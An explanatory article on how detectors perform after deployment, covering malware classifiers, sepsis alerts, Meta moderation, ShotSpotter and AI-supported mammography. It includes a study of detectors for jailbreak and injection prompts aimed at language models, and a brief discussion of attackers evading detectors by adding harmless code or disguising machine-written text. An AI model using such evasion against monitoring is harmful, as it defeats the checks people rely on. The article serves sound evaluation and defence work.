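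They trained detectors on the apps from 2014 and tested them on each month of 2015 and 2016. One was DREBIN, the detector that Pierazzi and colleagues later attacked with code copied from harmless apps. Another, MaMaDroid, looks at how an app's functions call one another. The results use the F1 score, which combines the positive predictive value *P* and the true-positive rate *R*:

F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*).

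The score is low if either *P* or *R* is low.

| How the researchers split the data | Malware in training and test | DREBIN F1 | MaMaDroid F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten-fold cross-validation | 10% | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| Harmless and malicious apps from different dates | 10% | 0.77 | 0.65 |
| Newer apps for training, older apps for testing | 10% | 0.76 | 0.49 |
| All three rules | 10% | 0.58 | 0.32 |
| Correct dates, but too much malware | 90% | 0.94 | 0.96 |

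Under all three rules, DREBIN failed mainly by missing new malware rather than by raising false alarms. Over the two years, its true-positive rate averaged only 48%, while its positive predictive value averaged 75%.

The bottom row shows how an unrealistic share of malware can hide this decline. When 90% of test apps are malicious, a program that flags every app has a true-positive rate of 100% and a positive predictive value of 90%, which gives an F1 score of 0.95. Both detectors also scored about 0.95.

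### Area under time

A single score for the whole test period depends on how many apps each month contributes. Pendlebury and colleagues therefore proposed a measure called area under time, or AUT, which joins the monthly scores with straight lines and takes the area below them:

AUT = [1 / (*N* − 1)] × Σ (*F*ₖ + *F*ₖ₊₁) / 2.

Here *N* is the number of months, *F*ₖ is the score in month *k*, and the sum runs from *k* = 1 to *N* − 1. If a detector has F1 scores of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5 in three successive months, the two pairs of consecutive months have averages of 0.8 and 0.6, so the AUT is (0.8 + 0.6) / 2 = 0.7.

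A detector that scored 0.7 every month would have the same AUT. AUT is useful for comparing detectors over a fixed period, but an operator deciding when to retrain needs the monthly scores.

Over 24 months, a neural network that used DREBIN's features had an AUT of 0.64, against 0.58 for DREBIN and 0.32 for MaMaDroid. Going by the detectors' original publications, MaMaDroid would have ranked first. Its best published F1 score was 0.99, from a shuffled test in which 86% of the apps were malicious. DREBIN did better than the neural network for the first few months and worse after that, so the choice between them depends on how often the operator plans to retrain. In cross-validation on the new data, the two would have looked about equally good.

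The size of the decline is specific to Android in those years. In an extended version of the study, Kan, McFadden and colleagues (2024) used 259,230 Android apps from 2014 to 2018 and added smaller tests on Windows programs and PDF files, where drift was less pronounced.

### From the sandbox to real machines

A detector can also fail on its first day of use because it was trained in a different place. In *ML-Based Behavioral Malware Detection Is Far From a Solved Problem*, Kaya, Chen and colleagues (2024) studied detectors that classify a program by what it does when it runs. These detectors read a trace, which lists the program's actions, such as creating files, starting processes and changing system settings.

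Researchers usually collect traces in a sandbox, an isolated computer where they can safely run suspicious programs. Security software on a customer's machine cannot wait for a sandbox run, so it has to classify the trace recorded on that machine. Very few researchers have such traces, because collecting them requires a large base of users who have agreed to share data.

Kaya and colleagues obtained about a million traces that a security company had recorded on its customers' Windows machines in more than 100 countries between January and July 2018. The traces came from about 900 malicious and 25,000 harmless programs that the company's earlier checks had failed to classify. For comparison, the researchers gathered traces of about 150,000 programs from two commercial sandboxes. They trained detectors on programs first seen before April 2018 and tested them on later ones. The table gives the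 share of malware detected at a false-positive rate of 1%.

| Training traces | Test traces | Standard training | With the researchers' improvements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandbox | Sandbox | about 95% | not tested |
| Sandbox | Real machines | 17% | 22% |
| Real machines | Real machines | 49% | 52% |

Even the 17% is somewhat inflated. The researchers had too few malicious programs to set some aside for choosing among versions of each model, so they averaged the results of the 20 versions that did best on the test itself. A developer with data from only one sandbox would have to choose by performance in that sandbox. For the best type of model, versions chosen that way caught 11% of malware on real machines.

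On real machines, behavioural detectors miss half or more of the malware that reaches them, but earlier checks have already removed the easy cases, so a smaller share of all malware gets through. If those checks stop 95% of malware and a behavioural detector catches 49% of the rest, together they stop about 97.5%.

#### What caused the drop

Those earlier checks also explain much of the gap. Kaya and colleagues kept the sandbox-trained model and sandbox traces but matched the test's mix of malware families to that on real machines. Detection fell from 93% to 63%. Malware that fits no known family, which is especially hard to classify, made up 24% of the malware on real machines but only 5% in the sandbox test.

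The harmless programs were also harder to classify. Many were updates to Windows Defender, Microsoft's antivirus software, and these updates change sensitive parts of the system much as malware does. A model trained on data from real machines gave them about 2.5 times the average score for harmless programs.

Programs also behave differently on different machines. The launcher for the game platform Roblox sometimes downloads a long list of files and sometimes starts a game. In one sandbox it wrote a log file and stopped, probably because it had no internet connection. Neither of the two sandboxes recorded a game starting, so a model trained on their traces had no examples of one of the program's two main uses. The researchers measured how much traces of related programs differ, on a scale from 0 for identical traces to about 1 for traces with nothing in common. For programs from the browser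 maker Opera, the average difference was 0.05 within one sandbox and 0.69 between real machines.

Wrong labels made the problem worse. Six of the 19 Roblox programs in the training data were labeled malicious because more than five antivirus products had flagged them, but none of the 29 in the test data were. The model learned to associate Roblox with malware and gave the Roblox programs in the test an average score of 40%. Such borderline programs, flagged by some products but fewer than 20, made up 28% of the test on real machines. Earlier studies often discarded them. When Kaya and colleagues did the same, the detection rate of the model trained on real machines rose from 49% to 67%. Discarding borderline programs therefore inflates a detector's results, but it is unclear how much of the rise is due to wrong labels, since these programs may be hard to classify even when labeled correctly.

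Finally, the sandboxes contained shortcuts that a detector could learn. In one sandbox, 3% of the programs left traces that mentioned a Spotify file, and all of those programs were malware. The file was probably there because of the software installed on that sandbox. On real machines, 0.2% of programs left traces that mentioned the file, and none of them was malicious.

Some malicious programs stop early when they recognise a sandbox, so a model can also learn the shortcut that a very short trace means malware. This rule raises the model's score in sandbox tests but fails on real machines, where very short traces are no more likely than longer ones to come from malware.

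The experiment with malware families separates the effect of harder programs from the other causes of the drop. The study does not measure how much variable behaviour, wrong labels and shortcuts each contribute to the remaining drop, from 63% to 17%.

### Withholding a whole collection

When data have no useful dates or known place of origin, researchers can still test for shift by withholding all the data from one source. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, did this for detectors of malicious prompts, which try to make a language model produce harmful material or follow an attacker's instructions. The detectors read a language model's internal activity as it processes a prompt.

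Fomin combined 18 public collections with 105,000 prompts in total. Six contained only malicious prompts and five contained only harmless ones, so a detector could often classify a prompt correctly by recognising which collection it came from. Cross-validation puts prompts from every collection in both the training and test data, so this shortcut raises the detector's score. In the stricter test, Fomin trained a detector on all but one collection, tested it on the one left out, and repeated this for each collection.

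Cross-validation gave an AUROC of 0.996 to 0.999 across four language models. The stricter test gave 0.829 to 0.920, a drop of 8.0 to 16.5 percentage points. Part of the drop may come from the way the test combines results. A separately trained detector scores each withheld collection, and the detectors' scores might not be on the same scale.

The results for single collections avoid that problem. One collection consists of harmless business emails from the energy company Enron. A detector wrongly flagged 0.8% of them after training on other emails from the collection, but 17.4% when its training included none of the collection.

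The measured drop also depends on which collections the researcher has. If several were produced by the same method, withholding one leaves similar data in the training set, and the test understates the drop an operator would see. If the collections don't resemble real traffic, the test could overstate or understate it.

#### Machine-written text

Detectors of machine-written text are constantly used on new subjects and on the output of new language models. PAN, a workshop series that runs competitions in text analysis, included a test of this kind in 2026. Each entry received a question, a chain of reasoning and an answer, and had to classify the reasoning as written by a person or by an AI system (Bevendorff, Fröbe and colleagues, 2026, *Overview of PAN 2026*). The questions were mainly about mathematics, programming and finance.

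The best of nine teams had a macro F1 score of 0.85, according to *Writerslogic at PAN 2026* (2026). Macro F1 is the average of two F1 scores, one for detecting machine-written texts and one for detecting human-written texts.

A macro F1 score does not show how often a detector wrongly flags human writing. Suppose a test has 100 human texts and 100 machine texts. A detector that wrongly flags 5 human texts and misses 25 machine texts has a macro F1 of 0.85, and so does one that wrongly flags 25 and misses 5. The second detector is five times as likely to flag a student's own writing, which could lead to a false accusation. A school choosing between detectors therefore needs to know each detector's false-positive rate on writing like that of its own students.

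### How much the remedies helped

The largest gains came from new labelled data from the time or place where the detector was used. Methods for making better use of the old data usually gained a few points.

Pendlebury and colleagues compared several ways of keeping DREBIN and MaMaDroid up to date. Full retraining adds every new app to the training data each month, with its correct label. Active learning adds only the apps with the least certain predictions, because their labels are likely to improve the model the most. Rejection leaves the model unchanged and sets aside apps with uncertain predictions for a person to inspect.

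| Remedy | Apps labelled in two years | DREBIN AUT | MaMaDroid AUT |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.58 | 0.32 |
| Rejection | 0 | 0.72 | 0.28 |
| Active learning, 1% of apps | 709 | 0.71 | 0.46 |
| Active learning, 5% | 3,589 | 0.78 | 0.62 |
| Active learning, 10% | 7,189 | 0.80 | 0.66 |
| Full retraining | 71,988 | 0.82 | 0.68 |

Labelling 5% of the apps achieved more than four-fifths of the gain from labelling them all. Pendlebury and colleagues cite an estimate that an average company can label 80 files a day by hand. At that rate, labelling the 5% (3,589 apps) would take about 45 days, and labelling all 71,988 would take about 900 days, longer than the two-year test.

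These gains are probably somewhat too high, because the labels came from settled antivirus verdicts, which an operator who retrains every month would not have yet.

Changing the share of malware in the training data needs no new labels. Raising it from 10% to 50% improved MaMaDroid's AUT from 0.32 to 0.53. Missed malicious apps fell from 5,689 to 2,689, but false alarms rose from 274 to 4,160, so whether this is an improvement depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. The same method raised DREBIN's AUT only from 0.58 to 0.62, with 25% malware in the training data.

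#### Remedies on real machines

For the behavioural detectors, replacing sandbox traces with traces from real machines raised detection from 17% to 49%. More real-machine traces would probably raise it further. In a separate experiment, detection was 35% with a quarter of the real-machine training data, 41% with half and 46% with all of it.

Kaya and colleagues tried several methods that did not need new traces. For the sandbox-trained model, they changed the mix of malware families in the training data to match the mix seen on real machines, which raised detection from 16.7% to 20.0%. This requires some knowledge of which families are active, and companies can get that from threat reports. Giving every family equal weight, a standard method for making models work well across groups, lowered detection to 15.9%. There were more than 600 families, and many had few examples or unreliable names.

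For the model trained on real machines, the researchers replaced yes-or-no labels with degrees of suspicion. A program flagged by 5 antivirus products got a label of 0.35, and one flagged by 20 or more got 1. This made the model less confident about doubtful cases and raised detection from 49.5% to 50.6%. A more complex model, which had more capacity to memorise wrong labels, improved from 43.5% to 49.2%.

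Invariant learning is meant to make a model ignore differences between machines. During training, the model receives two traces of the same program from different environments, and the loss rises if the model represents them differently. Adding this to the other changes raised detection from 20.0% to 21.6% for sandbox training and from 50.6% to 51.8% for training on real machines. The two sandboxes shared few shortcuts, so learning what their traces had in common should have removed many shortcuts. The small gain suggests that shortcuts were not the main problem, or that the method also removed useful clues.

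#### Rejecting unfamiliar inputs

Rejection needs no new training data, but the inputs it holds back still need a decision. Rejection raised DREBIN's AUT about as much as labelling 1% of the apps did, but it left 10,283 apps, about one in seven, for people to inspect. With MaMaDroid, it held back 3,595 apps and the AUT fell.

Rejecting unfamiliar inputs worked even less well when the shift was large. Kaya and colleagues added a check that measures how unlike the training data a trace is, and set it to reject 15% of traces from the sandbox. On real machines, the same setting rejected 68% of malware and 46% of harmless programs. The detector caught 25.6% of the malware that passed the check, up from 17% without it. But only 32% of malware passed, so the detector caught about 8% of all malware by itself. Any further benefit would have to come from people inspecting the rejected programs, including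 nearly half of all harmless ones.

A high rejection rate can still serve as a drift alarm, warning the operator that the data differ too much from the training data for the detector to be reliable. In this case the alarm would have gone off as soon as the sandbox-trained model was run on a customer's machine.

### Opponents who respond

All of these tests replay existing inputs. Criminals had presumably changed some of the malware from 2015 and 2016 to get past the antivirus products of the time, so the decline that Pendlebury and colleagues measured partly reflects those changes. But the criminals were not reacting to the detectors in the test. If a company deployed one of those detectors, malware writers could try their programs against it and keep the ones that got through, and its accuracy could fall faster than it did in the test.

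The remedies may also fail against an attacker. Invariant learning relies on features that stay the same from one machine to another, but an attacker may be able to change them. Rejection works only if malicious inputs look unfamiliar, and an attacker may make them look more familiar by adding code from harmless apps. Kaya and colleagues left such attacks out of their study and expect their models to be vulnerable to them. Fomin similarly warns that a detector whose performance drops only slightly on withheld collections may still fail against an attack designed to evade it.

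Researchers can include an attacker in the test. Li and colleagues did this by attacking a malware detector that they updated every month. For machine-written text, PAN works with ELOQUENT, another group of competitions, whose participants try to get disguised texts past detectors built by PAN's participants. In *UTS at ELOQUENT 2026 Voight-Kampff*, Galat and Rizoiu (2026) found that retraining a detector on the previous year's disguises stopped nearly all of them but left it vulnerable to texts in unfamiliar styles.

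## Measurements of detectors in use

A hospital or police force that runs a detector every day can judge it only from staff records, whereas researchers have labelled test data. Staff mostly investigate what the detector flags, so performance figures from detectors in use depend heavily on who checked the alarms and what they counted as an error.

### One sepsis model at four health systems

Epic released version 2 of its sepsis model in 2022, after version 1 turned out to rely on doctors' own orders. Epic says 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using version 2 by August 2025. The model combines many small decision trees and gives each patient a score from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes. Health systems can fine-tune it on data from past patients.

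*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* covers 227,091 visits to four US health systems, starting just after each switched to version 2 of the model. For each health system, the researchers found the threshold at which the model flagged 60% of sepsis cases before they met the Sepsis-3 definition.

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
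| Visits with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold that catches 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| False-positive rate | 17% | 12% | 6% | 4% |
| Positive predictive value | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases left out of the test | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |

Version 2 did better than version 1 at every site, but at most about a quarter of the patients it flagged had sepsis. At the same sensitivity, 7% to 14% of the patients flagged by version 1 had it.

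Alarms were more reliable at MetroHealth than at Michigan because the false-positive rate was only a quarter as high. Sepsis was less than half as common at MetroHealth, which by itself would have made alarms less reliable, so the base rate does not explain the differences between sites. The researchers suspect that the model detects sepsis more easily in patients who arrive with it than in those who develop it during a long, complicated stay. At Emory, 72% of cases began in the emergency department, compared with 39% at Michigan.

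The last row of the table makes the 60% sensitivity less impressive. In the first hour of a visit, the model's scores are unreliable until a blood count comes back, so Epic advises hospitals to ignore them. The researchers left out patients who met the sepsis criteria in that hour without a blood count. The model therefore caught 60% of the remaining 70% of cases at Michigan, or about 42% of the total.

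### Scoring patients and scoring predictions

The figures so far are based on one prediction per patient for the whole visit, but staff receive alerts at particular moments. The researchers therefore also judged each score separately, and counted a high score as correct if sepsis began within four hours. By this measure, staff would have to check 24 alerts at Emory and 69 at Michigan to find one correct alert. The number ranged from 21 to 35 when the window was extended to 12 hours, and from 4 to 8 when it covered the whole hospital stay.

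These counts include every score above the threshold as a separate alert, so a patient whose score stays high for three hours counts 12 times. Hospitals can mute the repeats, which reduces the number of alarms but does not make each one more accurate.

*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) compared the two ways of scoring on the same patients. It used 31,951 visits to the three Tufts Medicine hospitals near Boston, where version 2 was running without showing staff its scores. The hospitals had not fine-tuned the model. The threshold was 25, which Epic recommends for a first evaluation.

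| | One verdict per visit | One verdict per prediction |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.86 | 0.62 |
| Positive predictive value | 14.5% | about 4% |
| False alerts for each true one | 6 | 24 |

For the right-hand column, Tuttle and colleagues took a patient's highest score from the previous two hours, every hour, and checked whether sepsis began in the next eight hours. Suppose a patient's score is above the threshold at every check from hour 2 of a stay, and sepsis begins at hour 40. The model has one success and no errors when scored by visit, but 8 correct alerts, from hours 32 to 39, and 30 false ones when scored by prediction.

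Scoring by visit also treats patients with and without sepsis differently. For patients with sepsis, Tuttle and colleagues counted only the highest score in the eight hours before onset, which excluded any earlier false alarm. For everyone else, they counted the highest score of the whole visit. Half of those visits lasted less than five hours, which left little time for a false alarm. Long stays by patients without sepsis allow more time for false alarms, and may have led to more of them when Kamran and colleagues tested version 1 at Michigan.

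The fall in AUROC from 0.86 to 0.62 is probably not typical. At the four health systems, AUROC was only 0.03 to 0.07 lower when calculated per prediction rather than per visit. One likely reason for the larger fall is that Tuttle and colleagues calculated AUROC separately for each hour after admission and averaged the results. This excludes any gain in AUROC from scoring patients higher in the first hours, when most sepsis begins. The two studies found much more similar positive predictive values, with 3% to 5% per prediction at the four systems over a 12-hour horizon.

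A hospital can reasonably use the per-visit figures to choose patients for a watchlist, but the per-prediction figures better reflect the workload of a nurse who has to respond to each alarm.

Even within one hospital network, a single threshold can produce very different error rates for patients of different ages. Among patients without sepsis at Tufts, the model flagged 32% of those over 69 but less than 1% of those under 34. It caught 67% of sepsis cases in the older group and only 35% in the younger one.

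### More alarms during COVID-19

Counting alarms requires no labels, so a hospital can do it every day. But a rise in the count can mean that patients are sicker or that the detector has become less accurate.

Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, counted version 1's alerts from November 2019 to April 2020, with at most one per patient per day. Three weeks before the hospitals' first COVID-19 cases, 953 of 10,159 patients (9%) triggered an alert each day. Three weeks after, 1,363 of 6,634 patients (21%) did. The University of Michigan paused the alerts in April 2020, when nurses reported too many.

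Part of the rise in the percentage occurred because hospitals had cancelled planned operations, which left them with fewer of the healthier patients. If every patient who triggered an alert had stayed and only others had left, the share of patients with alerts would have risen from 9% to 14%. The cancellations cannot explain the 410 additional alerts a day, which raised the share to 21%.

Some of those alerts may have been correct. More than a quarter of hospitalised patients in the first wave needed intensive care or died, and a detector of severe illness should raise more alarms when more people are severely ill. Others may have been false alarms caused by distribution shift, since Epic had built the model years before COVID-19. Telling the two apart would require checking whether the share of correct alerts rose or fell, and Wong and colleagues did not measure accuracy. The alert counts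 therefore do not establish the claim in *Automated Interpretation of Lung Sounds by Deep Learning in Children With Asthma* that hospitals had to switch off a sepsis system because it could not adapt to changing patients.

Pausing the alerts could have been sensible in either case. Wong and colleagues point out that hospitals had designed their responses to sepsis alerts mainly for bacterial infections, so even a correct alert might have prompted the wrong treatment for COVID-19.

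### Mistaken removals at Meta

Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, announced in January 2025 that it would try to remove fewer posts by mistake. According to its *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025), the company removed millions of items a day in December 2024 and estimated that one or two in ten of those removals may have been wrong. The estimate excluded action against large spam attacks. Meta then switched off some automated systems, raised the thresholds of others and sometimes required several layers of review.

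Meta halved its mistakes in the United States by the end of March 2025, by its own count. Its *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) put the reduction at more than 75%.

A company can also reduce its mistakes by removing less. Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes* reports that Facebook's spam removals fell from 730 million in the last quarter of 2024 to 366 million in the first quarter of 2025. Halving removals would halve the mistakes even if the detectors were no more accurate. The spam figures don't cover the same removals as Meta's US figures, so we can't tell from them how much of the improvement came from removing less.

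Precision, Meta's term for the share of removals that were correct, is a better guide to accuracy. It is the positive predictive value of the whole process, including human reviewers' decisions. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) put it above 90% on Facebook and above 87% on Instagram. By mid-2026 it was about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram, according to Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026). If the December 2024 estimate covered similar removals, precision had risen from between 80% and 90%, a smaller change than one might infer from the fall in the number of mistakes.

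Meta also reported that it had wrongly removed less than 0.1% of everything people posted in the third quarter of 2025. Because the company removes less than 1% of posts, that figure is consistent with one removal in ten being wrong. Nightingale, in *Meta touts reduction in policy enforcement 'mistakes'*, gives Meta's count of wrongful removals for the quarter as more than 36.5 million items on Facebook and 16.2 million on Instagram.

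All these figures come from Meta. Meta's *Precision* (2025) explains that staff review a sample of removed items again under the company's rules. A removal counts as an error only if the rules did not call for it, so removing a post under an unreasonable rule counts as correct. Meta's *Report of Management on the Internal Controls* (2022) describes checks on earlier enforcement figures, but it covers only the last quarter of 2021, long before Meta published precision figures.

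### Gunshot alerts in New York

New York's police use ShotSpotter, a network of more than 2,000 microphones that listens for gunfire. Software picks out likely shots, an employee of the vendor listens to the recording, and the police receive an alert if the employee agrees that it is gunfire. The NYC Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Police Department’s Oversight*, published in June 2024, examined what officers found when they responded to the alerts.

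In each of the eight months the auditors sampled, officers confirmed between 8% and 20% of alerts as shootings. Of the 940 alerts in June 2023, officers confirmed 122 (13%) and could not confirm 771 (82%). They classed the other 47 (5%) as unfounded, for example because they found firecrackers. Confirmation required evidence such as a bullet casing, a victim, a video, a witness or an emergency call reporting a shooting. The auditors estimated that officers spent 427 hours that month checking the unfounded and unconfirmed alerts, counting one officer per alert.

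The vendor, SoundThinking (2024), replied that a lack of evidence does not prove that nobody fired. Revolvers do not eject casings, casings from a gun fired in a car may stay in the car, and many witnesses refuse to talk. This is a strong objection to treating unconfirmed alerts as errors. The company also supplied recordings of unconfirmed alerts that it considers obvious gunfire, but it chose the examples, so they do not show how common such cases are. If officers classified the other two groups correctly, between 13% and 95% of June's alerts were real gunfire.

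SoundThinking's own accuracy figures have the opposite weakness. Edgeworth Economics' *Independent Audit of the ShotSpotter Accuracy, 2019-2022* (2023), which SoundThinking commissioned, found an accuracy of 97.63% in 2022 and a false alert rate of 0.36%. It counted an error only if a police force reported one and SoundThinking's review agreed. Edgeworth checked whether police forces that rarely report errors had distorted the result and found a difference of less than one percentage point, but that check would not reveal a problem if most forces seldom reported errors.

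Matthews, Murray and Dean (2022) had raised the same objection about Chicago, where police found no evidence of a gun crime after 45,620 of 50,176 alerts. Those alerts affected the company's accuracy rate only if the police reported them as errors.

| Alerts or removals | Who judged them | What counted as an error | Share in error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook removals, mid-2026 | Meta | The item complied with Meta's rules | about 9% |
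| ShotSpotter, all clients, 2022 | Police forces and SoundThinking | Police reported a false alert and the company agreed | 0.36% |
| ShotSpotter, New York, June 2023 | Officers at the scene | Officers classed the alert as unfounded | 5% |
| The same New York alerts | Officers at the scene | Officers did not confirm a shooting | 87% |

New York City's comptroller, Brad Lander, later used the highest figure, describing nearly 87% of alerts as "false positives" in *Comptroller Lander Declines to Register ShotSpotter Contract Renewal* (2025). That label counts every unconfirmed alert as an error. His office had returned the contract because it broke procurement rules, not because of the audit.

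The contract itself ignored false alarms. It required a score of at least 90% on this formula:

alerts sent / (alerts sent + shootings missed + shootings wrongly dismissed).

In Manhattan in February 2022, ShotSpotter sent 105 alerts, missed 25 shootings and wrongly dismissed 5 others, for a score of 78%. The score counts every alert as a success, so 165 more false alerts would have raised it to 90%. A true sensitivity would count only the alerts for real shootings. The audit does not give the number of confirmed alerts for Manhattan that month. If a fifth of the alerts were confirmed, the highest share in any month the auditors sampled, ShotSpotter caught 21 of 51 confirmed shootings, or 41%.

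A low confirmation rate also needs to be compared with the rate for emergency calls about gunfire, because officers may fail to confirm many of those too. Duke University's Wilson Center could not make that comparison when it evaluated ShotSpotter in Fayetteville, because the data did not show whether officers had verified the reported shots.

### Cases that nobody flagged

An operator can estimate positive predictive value by checking alarms, but measuring sensitivity requires finding targets among the inputs that raised no alarm. New York's police learn of a missed shooting only from an emergency call or a patrol. SoundThinking cites a police estimate that 75% to 80% of gunfire in the city goes unreported. The company uses this estimate to explain why so many alerts go unconfirmed, but it also implies that the contract formula omits many missed shootings. If the police heard about only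 a quarter of missed shootings, Manhattan's 30 known failures in February 2022 would represent 120 in total, and the contract score would fall from 78% to 47%.

Hospital records can also hide a detector's misses. Under the Sepsis-3 definition used at the four health systems, a patient counts as having sepsis only if staff took a culture and gave antibiotics. If the model gives a sick patient a low score and the doctors also miss the infection, the record shows a correct decision not to raise an alarm.

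The low score may even contribute to the doctors' mistake. *Diagnostic suspicion bias and machine learning* describes how a model might score a patient as low risk only because doctors have ordered few tests. The score then reassures the doctor, who orders no more. The paper presents this as a theoretical risk, which would be hard to detect in records that never label such patients.

Meta can look for content its detectors missed because the posts are still available to inspect. It takes a random sample of views, including views of posts that no detector flagged, and has people label them. It uses the term "prevalence" for the share of views that showed content breaking its rules. On Facebook in the second quarter of 2026, prevalence was 0.07% to 0.08% for nudity and sexual activity.

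When violations are rare, random sampling requires labeling many views, since 10,000 would include only seven or eight of that kind. Meta's *Prevalence* (2025) describes sampling more heavily in places where violations are common. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy‑Violating Content with ML‑Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (2026) uses a model's risk scores to choose which views to sample, and a language model to label them. The analyst must correct for the uneven sampling to keep the estimate unbiased. If risky views are ten times as likely to be sampled, each one counts a tenth as much. A detector can therefore help measure its own misses, as long as views it scores as low-risk still have some chance of being sampled.

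Meta's sensitivity can't be calculated from prevalence and precision, because prevalence counts views and precision counts removed items. Prevalence also changes when the labelling changes. On Facebook, the prevalence of violent and graphic content rose from 0.06–0.07% to about 0.09% in early 2025, which Meta attributed partly to its effort to make fewer mistaken removals. By the third quarter it was 0.19–0.20%, but Meta attributed that quarter's increase largely to new training and procedures for the people who label the samples.

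### Alarms that change the outcome

Sometimes a detector's alarm changes the outcome that researchers later use to evaluate the detector. Suppose a model flags 100 patients, 40 of whom would deteriorate without treatment, and misses another 20 who do deteriorate. Its positive predictive value is 40% and its sensitivity is 67%. If doctors respond to the alarms and prevent 30 of the 40 from deteriorating, researchers will count only 10 alarms as correct and the other 90 as false. Measured positive predictive value then falls to 10% and sensitivity to 33%.

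Ansari, Baur and Admon simulated this effect in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* (2026). When a model's alerts raised the share of patients who received treatment by 16 percentage points, measured sensitivity was about 40% below its true value, and measured positive predictive value was about 65% below. A hospital that trusted those figures might retrain or abandon a useful model.

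Sepsis alerts can also make a model look more accurate than it is. An alert may prompt a doctor to order a culture and antibiotics, and those orders count toward the definition of sepsis. The researchers at the four health systems acknowledge that this may have inflated version 2's accuracy. They think the effect was small, because recorded sepsis did not become more common and version 1 had already been sending alerts. Running version 2 silently, as Tufts did, would have avoided the problem, but the four systems relied on the alerts for patient care.

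A model can do harm without any drop in its measured accuracy. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical hospital that reserves radiotherapy for the cancer patients whom a model predicts will live longest. The model predicts early death for patients with fast-growing tumours, so they don't get radiotherapy, although their tumours respond to it best. They then die sooner, as predicted, and the model's AUROC stays the same or rises.

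Ansari and colleagues propose correcting the measurements by estimating how many bad outcomes the additional treatment prevented. This requires a reliable estimate of the treatment's effect. Their method also handles only one prediction per patient, so it does not work for a model that scores patients every 15 minutes. A hospital could instead withhold alerts about randomly chosen patients and measure the model's accuracy on them. However, once staff rely on the alerts, withholding them may put those patients at risk.

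## Trials of what detectors change in people and outcomes

A hospital that withholds alerts about randomly chosen patients can learn whether the alerts improve outcomes, as well as how accurate they are. The trial compares outcomes for everyone in each group, including patients the detector missed and patients whose alerts staff ignored. Random assignment makes the groups similar on average, even in characteristics that nobody recorded.

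Better detection does not always lead to better survival. Taj, Osman and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, review two trials from Taiwan of models that read electrocardiograms, which record the heart's electrical activity. One model alerted doctors when a patient's heart was probably pumping weakly. Doctors newly diagnosed the condition in 1.5% of patients with the alerts and 1.1% without, but 30-day mortality was about the same (4.3% and 4.5%). The other model warned doctors when a patient was at high risk of dying. In that trial, 90-day mortality was 3.6% with the warnings and 4.3% without. Taj and colleagues consider the second trial more reliable, partly because the first changed its main outcome after registration.

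### AI-supported mammography in Sweden

Two radiologists normally read each screening mammogram in Sweden. The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI) tested whether one radiologist would be enough for most women if software sorted the images first. Between April 2021 and December 2022, a computer randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported reading or standard double reading.

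In the AI group, a program called Transpara scored each examination from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations scoring 1 to 9, and two read those scoring 10. The program also marked suspicious areas on examinations scoring 8 or more. Radiologists always made the final decision on whether to recall a woman for more tests. They knew which group's images they were reading, but rolled a die before each session to choose the group.

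The trial produced three main analyses, which cover different numbers of women and different outcomes.

| Analysis | Women assigned | Outcome | AI-supported | Standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interim safety check | First 80,033 | Cancers found per 1,000 women | 6.1 | 5.1 |
| Detection, full trial | 105,934 | Cancers found per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Final result | 105,934 | Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
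| Final result | 105,934 | Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |

*Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* (Lång, Josefsson and colleagues) reports the trial's interim results. Radiologists found 244 cancers with AI and 203 without, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reports a clearer increase of 29% in the full trial. In both analyses, radiologists made 44% fewer readings with AI (46,345 versus 83,231 in the interim analysis), but the trial did not measure the time saved.

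The false-positive rate was 1.5% in both groups. Most cancers were in women with the highest scores, which helps explain how radiologists could read so much less. At the interim check, 7% of women in the AI group had a score of 10, and they accounted for 208 of the 244 cancers found. Among women scoring 1 to 7, radiologists read about 5,000 examinations for each cancer they found. But the cancers that a single reader missed would show up only later.

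#### The interval-cancer result

Interval cancers are cancers that screening misses and doctors diagnose before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. MASAI was a non-inferiority trial, meant to show that the new method was not worse by more than a set margin. Its designers chose a margin of 20% more interval cancers after weighing the reduction in reading work against the risk of missed cancers.

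*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports that the interval cancer rate with AI was 0.88 times the rate with standard screening. The 95% confidence interval, the range of values reasonably compatible with the data, ran from 0.65 to 1.18. The trial's test required the upper end to be below 1.20, and it was. But the range includes 1, so the trial did not show that AI reduces interval cancers. The rates correspond to about 82 women with interval cancers in the AI group and 93 in the other.

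MASAI tested the scores, the marks and the new reading rules together, so its results do not show how much each contributed. It also used only one reading centre, one make of X-ray machine and one version of the software. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* found that a newer version gave the top score to 93.5% of the cancers that screening had found, and an older version to 87.1%. Both versions gave the top score to about 45% of interval cancers. A clinic that updates the software may get different results from those in the trial.

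### Extra cancers and overdiagnosis

Overdiagnosis is the correct detection of a disease that would never have caused illness or death. The patient may have surgery, radiotherapy and years of worry without any benefit. Training does not discourage a detector from flagging such tumours, because biopsies confirm that they are cancer and they are labelled as positive cases.

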